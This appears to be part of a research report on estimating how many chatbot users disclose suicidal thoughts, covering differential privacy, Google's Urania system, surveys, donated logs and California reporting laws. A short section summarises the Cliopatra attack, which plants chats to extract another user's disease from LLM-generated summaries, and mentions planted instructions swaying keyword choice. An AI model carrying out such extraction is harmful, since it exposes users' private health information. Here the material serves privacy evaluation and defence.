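Secure hardware is a compromise between the two. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses a language model to summarise texts inside a trusted execution environment and adds noise when it combines the results. If the noise is also added inside that environment, the company's staff never see a label, yet the noise is as small as in the Laplace version. Users then have to trust the maker of the processor.

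### How the privacy loss adds up

Each new figure about the same people reveals a little more about them. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) gives the basic rule that two releases with an epsilon of 1 have a combined epsilon of 2. A company that publishes a weekly figure at epsilon 1 therefore reaches a total epsilon of 52 after a year.

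If a phone adds new random noise to its answer each week, it will send "yes" about 38 times for a user who is flagged in all 52 weeks, and about 14 times for a user who is never flagged. No single answer proves whether a user was flagged, but the company could easily tell these two people apart by the end of the year.

Laplace noise also averages out. If the employer's two figures were published every week for a year and the same people were flagged each time, a reader could average the 52 differences. The noise in that average would be small enough to show whether the guard was among the people flagged.

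To keep the year's total at 1, the company has to divide it among its releases. Each release in the table gives the average weekly count for the period it covers. Someone flagged every week changes that average by only one, however long the period is.

| Releases per year | Epsilon for each release | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.019 | 74 users |
| 12 | 0.083 | 17 users |
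| 4 | 0.25 | 5.7 users |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 users |

Publishing one average a year adds less noise than publishing every week because the company draws noise only once, using all of epsilon. A reader who averaged the 52 weekly figures would get a result with noise of about 10 users, seven times as much as in the single yearly figure. The company also doesn't need to keep a marker on anyone for a year, since it can calculate the yearly average from the 52 weekly totals.

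A company the size of OpenAI can publish weekly figures with little loss of accuracy, because noise of 74 users is tiny compared with 1.2 million. For the app with 30 cases, weekly figures would be meaningless, quarterly ones would have an error of about 19%, and yearly ones would be accurate enough. More advanced privacy accounting, with noise from a normal distribution and a delta of one in ten billion, would reduce the weekly noise from 74 users to about 50.

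Some of this report's earlier recommendations also use up epsilon. Publishing results for the same week under both an old and a new definition counts as two releases, and each uses epsilon. Publishing severity levels separately uses no extra epsilon, as long as each user is counted only at the highest level they reached.

### Noise for the reviewers' results

Calculations made after adding the noise don't weaken the privacy guarantee, so a company can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to a noisy count. But the error rates in the formula also come from people's conversations, and one person can have a surprisingly large effect on them.

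In the stratified audit described earlier, reviewers found three missed cases among 20,000 unflagged users, and each represented about 40,000 people. One person could therefore change the final estimate by 40,000, which Laplace noise of one or two users would not hide. The company should instead add noise to the number of missed cases before scaling it up. At epsilon 1, noise of 1.4 cases becomes about 56,000 users, or 0.007 percentage points. The audit's standard error is about 0.01 points, so the noise would noticeably reduce precision.

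Random sampling reduces the problem because an unflagged user has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being in the sample. If the company sets the noise for an epsilon of 8 among the sampled users, and no one outside the company knows who was sampled, the epsilon for any unflagged user is about 0.07. The noise then adds less than 0.001 points to the error.

### Urania

Google has built a system that applies differential privacy to the harder task of finding out what people talk to chatbots about. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, designed it as an alternative to Anthropic's Clio with a mathematical guarantee. It works in four steps:

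1. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system turns each summary into an embedding.
2. A clustering program with built-in noise chooses the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that look too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
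4. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster from the keywords alone.

The last model never sees a conversation, so a user who planted instructions in a chat could not make it repeat someone else's secret. At worst, the instructions could affect which keywords were chosen.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Clio's code was not public, so they built a simplified version without noise for comparison. They measured how many of the topics found by that version also appeared in Urania's results. The total epsilon in the table is the epsilon Urania used for clustering and keywords, plus 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for making the list of keywords.

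| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keywords | Total | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Without noise, Urania found 91%. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which. Rare topics such as suicide are obvious candidates.

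A language model that compared descriptions from Urania and the simplified Clio preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because in a separate test the model gave each system an average score below 1.4 out of 5. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio called the topic "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania called it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" was not on its list of keywords. Urania could miss conversations about suicide in the same way if its list lacked the right words.

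### Attacks on Urania

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell from the output that one sensitive health conversation was among 100 synthetic ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania, at a total epsilon of 21, and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu call this "significantly stronger protection". But with 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The attack was also too weak to reveal much about either system.

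The Cliopatra attack, which plants chats to draw out another user's disease, was a harder test. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on a simplified version of Urania and measured how often the attacker was right when they believed they had found the disease. The attacker was right every time against Clio, but only 15% to 51% of the time against Urania at epsilon 25, depending on the language model. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could not trust it. At epsilon 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time.

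With an epsilon of 25, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 72 billion, so the mathematical guarantee is practically worthless. The noise still helped a great deal against this attack, as Desfontaines also stressed in his post. But a cleverer attack might do better, and only a small epsilon can rule that out.

Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user. Liu et al. and Annamalai et al. both note that people usually have more than one conversation. A user who discussed suicidal thoughts in ten conversations would have a total epsilon ten times the stated one.

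### Newer systems and fixed questions

Google researchers have since tried to reduce the loss of quality. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Urania's results get worse rapidly as epsilon shrinks, and replaces the noisy clustering with a language model that proposes topics from noisy keyword counts. The operator can choose to protect whole people instead of single conversations. If the noise is so strong that no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. That makes the output more readable, but a topic's presence on the list is then no evidence that any user discussed it, so a topic called "thoughts of self-harm" would need a count next to it.

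A count of suicidal users avoids most of these difficulties because the question is fixed in advance and the answer is one number. Google has used Urania in this way on real traffic, and the conference talk *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) discussed the difficulties of using the system in practice. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the background, and the researchers published only noisy statistics. The total epsilon for everything in the paper was at most 0.04, with privacy protected at the level of a single conversation.

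If a company used an epsilon of 0.04 for a single count, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 35. If 0.10% of a sample of 2.1 million conversations involved suicidal ideation, the count would be 2,100, and the standard deviation would be less than 2% of it. So a company can give a strong privacy guarantee and still count a rare condition accurately, as long as it asks only a few questions of the data.

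Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not have people check the model's answers against the conversations, and they describe their results as directional, "but not necessarily precise". Directional results are acceptable for learning whether marketers or teachers ask for more text in their images, but not for measuring suicidal ideation, because an unchecked classifier could easily double the figure.

### Noise compared with other errors

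The next table compares the sources of error when a company runs the imaginary classifier from earlier (90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity) on a million randomly chosen users and the true prevalence is 0.15%. The last column scales each error to 800 million users.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate (percentage points) | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise at epsilon 1 | 0.0002 | 1,300 users |
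| Sampling a million users | 0.005 | 43,000 users |
| Sensitivity wrong by 10 points | 0.02 | 150,000 users |
| Specificity wrong by 0.05 points | 0.06 | 444,000 users |
| Randomised answers at epsilon 1 | 0.1 | 850,000 users |

The first, second and last rows are standard deviations, and the other two show how much an error of the stated size would change the estimate. The error in specificity would change it by more than a third, which is over 300 times as large as the Laplace noise.

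A company therefore can't reasonably withhold its overall figure on the grounds that privacy protection would make it inaccurate. The noise also couldn't explain a change from 0.15% to 0.12%. Noise is the only error in the table whose size the company knows exactly, and the company can publish that size without weakening the protection.

The sources of error rank in the same order for the app with 20,000 users, even though the noise is a larger share of its count. An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity would change its estimate by about 11 users out of 30. Chance, including chance in the classifier's errors, would change it by about 7.6 users, and the noise by only 1.6. With numbers this small, the company would gain more from checking each flag than from using a larger epsilon.

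### What the noise doesn't protect

Differential privacy applies only to what a company publishes, after the company has processed the conversations and marked some accounts as suicidal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not address the risks of collecting the data in one place or having another company's model process it. Deleting the weekly markers promptly would protect a user against a hacker or a court order more than halving epsilon would.

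Adding noise also doesn't stop readers from drawing conclusions about groups. Suppose a company published an accurate figure, with noise added, showing that people who use its chatbot between 3 and 5 a.m. are ten times as likely as others to express suicidal thoughts. An employer who knew that an applicant was often online at that hour might hold it against them. The figure would have been almost the same without the applicant's data, so the privacy guarantee would hold even though the applicant was harmed. The company has to judge before publishing whether a breakdown like that is worth the risk.

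## Checking the figure against surveys and public or donated chats

Outsiders have to take a company's figure largely on trust, even after the company has corrected its count and added noise. Without access to the company's logs, researchers can still survey people about what they tell chatbots and study conversations that users have published or donated. These methods cannot confirm a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users, but they can help outsiders judge whether it is plausible.

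### Two national surveys of young Americans

The strongest surveys come from a team led by RAND researchers that has twice asked a national sample of people in the US aged 12 to 21 whether they turn to AI for mental health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1% had done so. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, published in June 2026, found that 19.2% had.

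| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | February–March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Source of respondents | Two panels recruited at random from US households | One of those panels |
| Answered | 1,058 of 2,125 (49.8%) | 1,009 of 1,727 (58.4%) |
| Question | Advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | Mental health advice from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
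| Had ever done so | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| Did so at least monthly, among those users | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Did so at least monthly, among all respondents | 8.6% | 8.2% |

The researchers describe an increase of almost half in a year, but the two rounds of fieldwork were only eight or nine months apart. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of six percentage points in samples of this size. However, the second question also covered stress, which is common among students, and the researchers dropped one of the two panels. Regular use also seems to have barely changed (last row). If the growth was real, most of it came from people who asked chatbots for advice only occasionally.

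A third survey from the same autumn produced a different figure because its definition was narrower. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that the research company Surgo Health interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24. About 12% said they were struggling with their mental health and using AI to deal with it. This definition would exclude a student who asked for advice after one bad day, whom the RAND question would include.

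In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of the users had told nobody that they asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, so a survey of parents or doctors would miss most of them. But none of the three surveys can show how many respondents had written to a chatbot about suicide, because the questions covered mental health in general.

### Surveys that ask about suicidal thoughts

One survey, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It questioned 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and found that 35.3% used AI on at least one day in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns, and that 18.2% had thought about killing themselves at least "sometimes" in the past year.

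Among respondents who used AI this way and had ever seen a mental health professional, 120 reported suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is 6.6% of the whole sample, or 44 times OpenAI's 0.15%, and it excludes AI users who had never seen a professional. But Ueda and colleagues did not ask whether those people had told the AI about their suicidal thoughts, and some could have talked to it months later about something else, such as a difficult boss.

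After adjusting for symptoms, age and other factors, the study found that people with suicidal thoughts were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health. They did have 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, such as those who used it for this purpose every day. There were only 99 heavy users, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If this pattern holds more widely, suicidal users will make up a larger share of messages than of accounts, which is another reason to count users.

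The sample represents the whole country poorly because its members belong to a commercial online panel. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* shows how much this can matter. Of the American adults surveyed, 24% used language models for mental health. After adjusting for a likely excess of keen technology users in the sample, the researchers estimated that 13 to 17 million people did so, or only about 5% to 6% of US adults.

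Two other studies covered suicide but not how often people disclose suicidal thoughts. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026), 58 people with depression or anxiety were less inclined to seek help from a chatbot than from friends, family or professionals. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 13.0% said a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. That question was about what the chatbot wrote, so the percentage doesn't show how many users were suicidal.

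### Why a yearly rate and a weekly flag measure different things

National rates of suicidal thoughts are much higher than 0.15%. The second RAND paper cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide, and *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* explains that the question covered the previous 12 months. Among adults in England, the yearly rate was 6.7%. The Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention nonprofit, found that 36% of LGBTQ+ young people had seriously considered suicide in the past year.

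Suppose a student had suicidal thoughts during two weeks in February. She would answer yes to a survey question about the past year until the following February, but a company could include her in its weekly count at most twice, and only if she wrote to its chatbot about the thoughts. If she wrote only that she couldn't cope, a classifier would probably not flag her.

A classifier can also flag people whom a survey would not count. It might flag a user for a short story about suicide, or a survey respondent might deny thoughts she had described to a chatbot the night before. The populations differ too, since surveys include people who never use chatbots, while OpenAI's percentage covers only active users worldwide.

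### Public chats and the AI Observatory

Public collections of conversations don't rely on people's memory, because researchers can read what people wrote. The best known is WildChat, which McBain and colleagues used to show how much a count can depend on the definition used. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), people who used WildChat's chatbots had to consent twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, so the users were probably more technical than most. Some shared sensitive information despite having agreed to publication, but someone in crisis may well avoid a chatbot that publishes what they write.

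Publishers also remove sensitive conversations. The French government runs a site where people compare chatbots. According to *compar:IA* (2026), a language model checks each conversation for personal or sensitive information before publication, and the site leaves out the whole conversation if the model finds any. This removes about 5% of conversations. If 0.10% of conversations involved suicidal ideation, they could all be among that 5%, and a researcher would find none in the public data. But the site offers the raw data for research under restricted access.

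Company usage reports have a similar weakness. The AI Observatory, a research project led by Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre, found in 2026 that the filters used in these reports drop many sensitive conversations. If 0.10% of conversations involve suicidal ideation and a filter removes 40% of those but only 5% of the rest, the share among the remaining conversations would be about 0.06%. Readers could not detect that drop, though they might notice if a subject disappeared altogether, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* did when it found no mention of erotic content in two companies' reports.

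The criticism applies most clearly to reports on what people use chatbots for. OpenAI's 0.15% figure came from an analysis that looked for signs of distress, and nothing published shows whether that analysis used the same filters. A company should state which filters it applied before counting and how many conversations each one removed.

The Observatory's data are too small to provide a competing estimate. Guo reports that they contain 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, drawn from seven datasets collected with users' consent. Even if the sample were random, a prevalence of 0.10% would mean about 25 conversations involving suicidal ideation, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.15%. The data are more useful for comparing chatbots, since Longpre says no single company's report "tells the whole story".

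### What donated logs can show

Donated logs can contain a person's entire history with a chatbot, which public collections rarely do. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, an average of about 21,000 each. The researchers found that users and chatbots both contributed to delusions. Their work relied in part on the Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that has collected almost 450 accounts of "delusional spirals", in which a user becomes absorbed in false beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot.

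People sent in these logs because something had gone wrong, so the collection can't show how common delusions are, but it can show how conversations develop. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, says only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. If suicidal disclosures follow a similar pattern, a company that checked only conversations about mental health would miss most of them.

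Filtering can change a donated sample as much as the donors' choices do. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. The researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. That left 145 transcripts, made up of 47 of the 57 from Replika but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. Combined percentages calculated before and after this step would apply to two very different populations.

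A British study gives an idea of how large the bias can be. In *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, 84% of participating mental health patients had told someone about their suicidal thoughts, compared with 44% in a review of earlier studies. The researchers suggest that people willing to join such a study may also be more willing to confide in others. People who donate chat logs may be similarly open, or they may delete their most painful conversations before donating.

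Researchers can measure part of this bias by giving the same questionnaire to people who donate their logs and people who refuse. If 7% of donors and 12% of refusers report suicidal thoughts in the past year, the donated logs probably understate how often people disclose them. But this comparison won't show whether donors held back particular conversations.

Evidence is scarcest for teenagers. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal young people and found that none had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. All four researchers work at Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service.

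### Comparing the surveys with OpenAI's 0.15%

The survey results can be combined into a rough expectation for the number of people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in a given week. The calculation starts with 10,000 weekly users and takes four steps:

1. Of the 10,000, 670 had suicidal thoughts in the past year, if the English rate of 6.7% applies.
2. About 52 have them in a given week, if each of the 670 has them in four weeks of the year on average.
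3. About 18 of those discuss their mental health with a chatbot that week, if they do so at the 35.3% rate in Ueda and colleagues' sample.
4. About 8 of those mention the suicidal thoughts, if they are as open with a chatbot as mental health patients in the review of earlier studies were with other people (44%).

The expected share is therefore 0.08%, about half of OpenAI's 0.15%. The real gap is wider, because the 0.08% covers suicidal thoughts of any severity and OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent. If a quarter of the disclosures included such signs, the comparable figure would be 0.02%.

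The next table shows what happens to the 0.08% when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Values tried | Resulting weekly share |
|---|---|---|
| Users with suicidal thoughts in the past year | 6.7% to 18.2% | 0.08% to 0.22% |
| Weeks per year in which they have them | 1 to 26 | 0.02% to 0.52% |
| Share who discuss mental health with a chatbot that week | 3.2% to 50% | 0.01% to 0.11% |
| Share of those who mention the suicidal thoughts | 44% to 84% | 0.08% to 0.15% |

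The upper value in the first row comes from Ueda and colleagues. In the third row, 3.2% is the share of all respondents in the second RAND survey who asked a chatbot for advice at least weekly. The 50% is rounded. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of adult AI users in severe distress turn to AI for help. That figure may not refer to a single week.

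Of the four assumptions, the number of weeks affects the gap most, and it is the only one not based on a survey. Greater openness can't close the gap. Even if everyone in the third step mentioned their suicidal thoughts, the share would reach only 0.18%, or less than 0.05% with planning or intent. The expected share with planning or intent would match OpenAI's 0.15% if people had suicidal thoughts in about 30 weeks of the year instead of four. Thirty weeks seems high for an average, though some people have such thoughts almost constantly.

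Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's 0.15% includes false flags or because ChatGPT's users are more troubled than the English population. Several smaller differences could also add up. With the yearly rate from Ueda and colleagues and 11 weeks instead of four, the calculation gives 0.15% for planning or intent.

The expected share of disclosures is about 0.002% if all four assumptions take their lowest values and almost 4% if they all take their highest. OpenAI's figure falls within that range, but so would nearly any figure a company was likely to publish. Comparing it with the surveys can therefore reveal only a very large error.

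Researchers could narrow the range by asking people who had suicidal thoughts in the past year how many weeks they had them and whether they ever wrote about them to a chatbot. A survey of 10,000 users would include about 670 such people, enough to estimate a percentage to within about four points. Asking all 10,000 about the past seven days would be inefficient, because only about eight would have disclosed such thoughts to a chatbot that week.

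Such a survey would face some of the same ethical problems as an anonymous count. Ueda and colleagues could not follow up with the 328 respondents who reported suicidal thoughts, and their questionnaire included no crisis resources. A new survey should at least show every respondent a crisis line.

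## What regulators ask for and what the figures can tell them

Surveys can reveal only large errors in a company's figure, so regulators who want better evidence have to get it from the companies. California will start collecting counts of crisis referrals in 2027, but these are a poor measure of how many users are suicidal.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. The act applies to anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" to users in the state. It defines this as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The definition isn't limited to apps marketed as companions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer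 Protection wrote in *Companion chatbots* (2026), its analysis of a later bill, that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots too.

Operators must have a protocol that refers users to a hotline or text line if they express suicidal ideation or self-harm. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The report may not contain personal information about users, and the office will post the data online.

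The first reports will therefore cover 2026. A company that had not started logging its notifications by January would have to search a year of stored conversations to count them.

The act doesn't define what counts as one notification. If a user sees the same banner in ten conversations, the total presumably rises by ten. The company could choose whether to count hotlines that the chatbot mentions in its replies. This choice matters a lot because a chatbot may offer a hotline even when its classifier flags nothing, as Ash usually did. The act also doesn't specify whether the total covers only Californians. Referrals for self-harm count even if the user has no wish to die.

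Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the report includes no such measurement. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) that the act doesn't define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation". The report may include only the items listed in the act, so an operator that wanted to disclose its number of users or its classifier's error rates would have to publish them elsewhere.

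### The counts that lawmakers dropped

An earlier version of the bill would have required figures closer to prevalence. Operators would have had to report each year how often they had detected suicidal ideation by users and how often a chatbot had itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the text of 3 July 2025. They would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary of the findings. By 4 September, lawmakers had replaced both counts with the number of referrals and removed the audits, according to the Legislature's analysis of the amended text.

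That analysis gives no reason for the change, and no public explanation from a lawmaker had been found by early December 2026. Lawmakers most likely compromised with industry. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, and other groups had argued that the reports and audits would impose significant costs on general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The state's own costs were not an obstacle, since its public health department expected to collect and publish the data with existing staff.

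The reactions also suggest a compromise. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) came to support a bill it had first opposed, according to Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025). Tech Oversight (2025), an advocacy group, published a letter of 7 September that withdrew support and warned that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". California's pediatricians also withdrew their support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). But the amendments weakened several parts of the bill at once, so these reactions can't show why the counts in particular were removed. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 three days after the letter.

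The dropped counts would have been better than a count of referrals, but they also had weaknesses. The number of detections depends on the classifier, and the draft did not ask for the number of users to compare it with. The number of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been hard to interpret, because it would have combined cases where the chatbot encouraged suicide with cases where it asked a despairing user directly about suicidal thoughts, as a nurse using the Columbia scale does.

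Comparing detections with referrals would have provided the most useful information, because a gap would show how often a company's system detected a suicidal user without making a referral. Neither version of the bill required both numbers.

### The 2026 bill on human review

In 2026 Assembly Member Gail Pellerin proposed a stricter law, AB 1988. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences analysed the 14 April version in *Companion Chatbots* (2026). That version would have required operators to monitor conversations for "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the user would have received a warning and contact details for the national 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. After another within 72 hours, the chatbot would have stopped replying until a human moderator had reviewed the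 messages and decided what to do. The original bill proposed a 20-minute pause with no human review.

Suppose a company's classifier flags 6,400 users in a week, and flags a third of them again within 72 hours. Moderators would have to review about 2,100 paused conversations. At five minutes each, that would take about 180 hours, a week's work for more than four full-time moderators. Users flagged by mistake would be locked out of the chatbot until a moderator reached them.

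From 2028, operators would also have had to report all crisis expressions they detected, the duration and conditions of each pause, and any action they took. Read literally, this meant listing each event instead of giving a total, and the list might even have included users' own words with identifying details removed. A total would have been much safer, but it would still have mixed suicidal statements with threats against other people, because the definition of a crisis expression covered both.

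CCIA (2026) opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. It argued that human review and reporting could endanger the privacy of people discussing sensitive topics, and that the definition could capture speech that was not about a crisis. The objection to human review is strong, since reviewers would read the conversations of many users who were in no danger. The objection to reporting applies to a list of events but hardly to a yearly total.

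The bill passed the Assembly and reached the Senate in May. Its author then canceled three committee hearings in June, the last marked as final, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The legislative session ended on 31 August, and the bill appears to have died with it.

### Other reporting duties

California passed another chatbot law in 2026, SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots. Newsom signed it on 10 September. Operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. They will also need independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

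Under the 25 June version of the bill, auditors would send confidential reports to the state's attorney general every year. The attorney general would publish an annual report about the audits and give researchers access to aggregated data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers amended the bill twice more in August, so the final details may differ. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists SB 243's section on referrals among those the bill amends, but not its section on yearly reports, so California will still collect the count that lawmakers settled on in 2025.

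Elsewhere, the 2025 laws mainly cover what chatbots must tell users. Maine and Utah require telling users that they are talking to an AI, and New York also requires reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a yearly number only for California in its comparison of these laws.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The agency decides which of their answers to publish. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These reports cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't show how common a problem is.

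### Two companies with the same users

Referral counts can be misleading. In a hypothetical week, companies A and B each have a million users, 1,500 of whom express suicidal ideation. Each company refers every flagged user once. A's classifier is sensitive but flags many users wrongly, while B's is stricter.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 99.95% |
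| Suicidal users referred | 1,425 | 900 |
| Suicidal users missed | 75 | 600 |
| Other users referred | 4,993 | 499 |
| Total referrals | 6,418 | 1,399 |

B's users are just as likely to be suicidal as A's, and B misses eight times as many suicidal users as A does. Yet B would look safer on a state website because it made less than a quarter as many referrals.

B's total is also close to the true number of 1,500, but only because its 499 false flags happen to nearly offset the 600 people it misses. Anyone who knew both companies' error rates could apply the Rogan-Gladen correction and get 1,500 for each.

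A doesn't do better in every way. Nearly four in five of its referrals go to people who are not suicidal, so it could not reasonably use the same flags to alert parents under SB 1119.

Changes over time are just as hard to compare. If the number of suicidal users doubled to 3,000 at both companies, B's referrals would rise by 64%, to about 2,300. A's would rise by only 22%, to about 7,800, because most of its referrals are false flags, and the number of those would barely change. Small design choices can also change which company reports more referrals. Without that increase in suicidal users, if B repeated its notice at every flagged message and the average flagged user saw it five times, B would report about 7,000 referrals and appear to have the bigger problem.

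### When a chatbot notices distress but doesn't refer

The example assumes that every flagged user gets a referral. However, research reported in TIME in October 2026 found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to help (Nix, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*).

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published that month, reports the same finding in detail. It tested 25 AI models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of each conversation and a list of what a good reply should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one action on the list that would have connected the user with help.

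The researchers examined 200 of the incomplete replies and found that the model had offered some route to human help during the conversation in 94.5% of cases, and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If models that met every item on the list also named one, then models named neither in about 8% of the conversations where they had recognized the crisis (23% of the 35.3% with incomplete replies). The more common failing was advice that was too generic or left out a step.

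The differences between models matter more for a referral count. Each model went through the relevant conversations three times, for about 2,100 runs per model. One model recognized the crisis in 1,786 runs and another in 322. If two companies built chatbots on these models and sent a notice whenever the model recognized a crisis, one would report more than five times as many referrals as the other for the same users.

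The real gap would probably be smaller. The test counted a crisis as recognized only if the reply met every item about recognition, and clinicians disagreed about whether a reply had to name the distress outright. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the classifiers and helpline banners that companies add to their apps. But the results show that a low count can result from a model failing to recognize crises.

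A referral count probably also leaves out many people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, because models are likely to miss them. In a test by the company Mpathic with 300 role-played conversations designed by clinicians, models handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

### The incentive to look less closely

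Publishing referral counts rewards companies like B. B's smaller number looks better, and B sends fewer users notices they don't need and leaves less evidence for a lawsuit. The parents in the 2025 lawsuit say OpenAI's classifier flagged 377 messages. If it had missed them, the company would not have to explain that number in court.

SB 1119 could strengthen this incentive. If the bill requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat, as Lecher describes it, a company that detects fewer threats would have to send fewer alerts.

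SB 243 pushes in the other direction to some extent. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a company's duty to refer a user to crisis services depends on what the user expressed, not on whether the company noticed. But someone who never received a notice may not know that the law required one. The threat of lawsuits may also lead companies to attach a hotline number to every sad message and present the resulting millions of referrals as proof of diligence.

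A regulator could reduce both incentives by judging companies on the users they miss. For example, it could send the same scripted conversations to every company's chatbot and record how many led to a referral. It would have to keep the scripts secret so companies couldn't prepare for them, as Rein and colleagues do with half of their conversations. In a test of 300 conversations, A would refer about 285 of the simulated users and B about 180, a difference too large to be chance.

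Such a test invades nobody's privacy, but it might overstate sensitivity for both companies because reserved users are hard to simulate. It would also show little about false flags, which depend on what ordinary users write.

### What the numbers can and cannot support

Even a rough prevalence figure can show the scale of the problem. If OpenAI's 0.15% were wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the number of people affected would still be between 400,000 and 3.6 million a week. A regulator would probably conclude at either end of that range that the problem deserves attention. Changes in a company's figure over time can also be informative if the classifier and the rule for showing notices stay the same, or if the company runs the old and new versions side by side.

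Crisis services could use referral counts to plan. If 5% of A's 6,418 referred users contacted a hotline, the hotline would receive about 320 extra contacts a week. The raw count is more useful here than an estimate of how many users are suicidal, since a lonely user who is not suicidal may call too. Nobody has published the percentage of referred users who contact a hotline. A company could estimate it by counting how often people tap the hotline link, without recording who they are.

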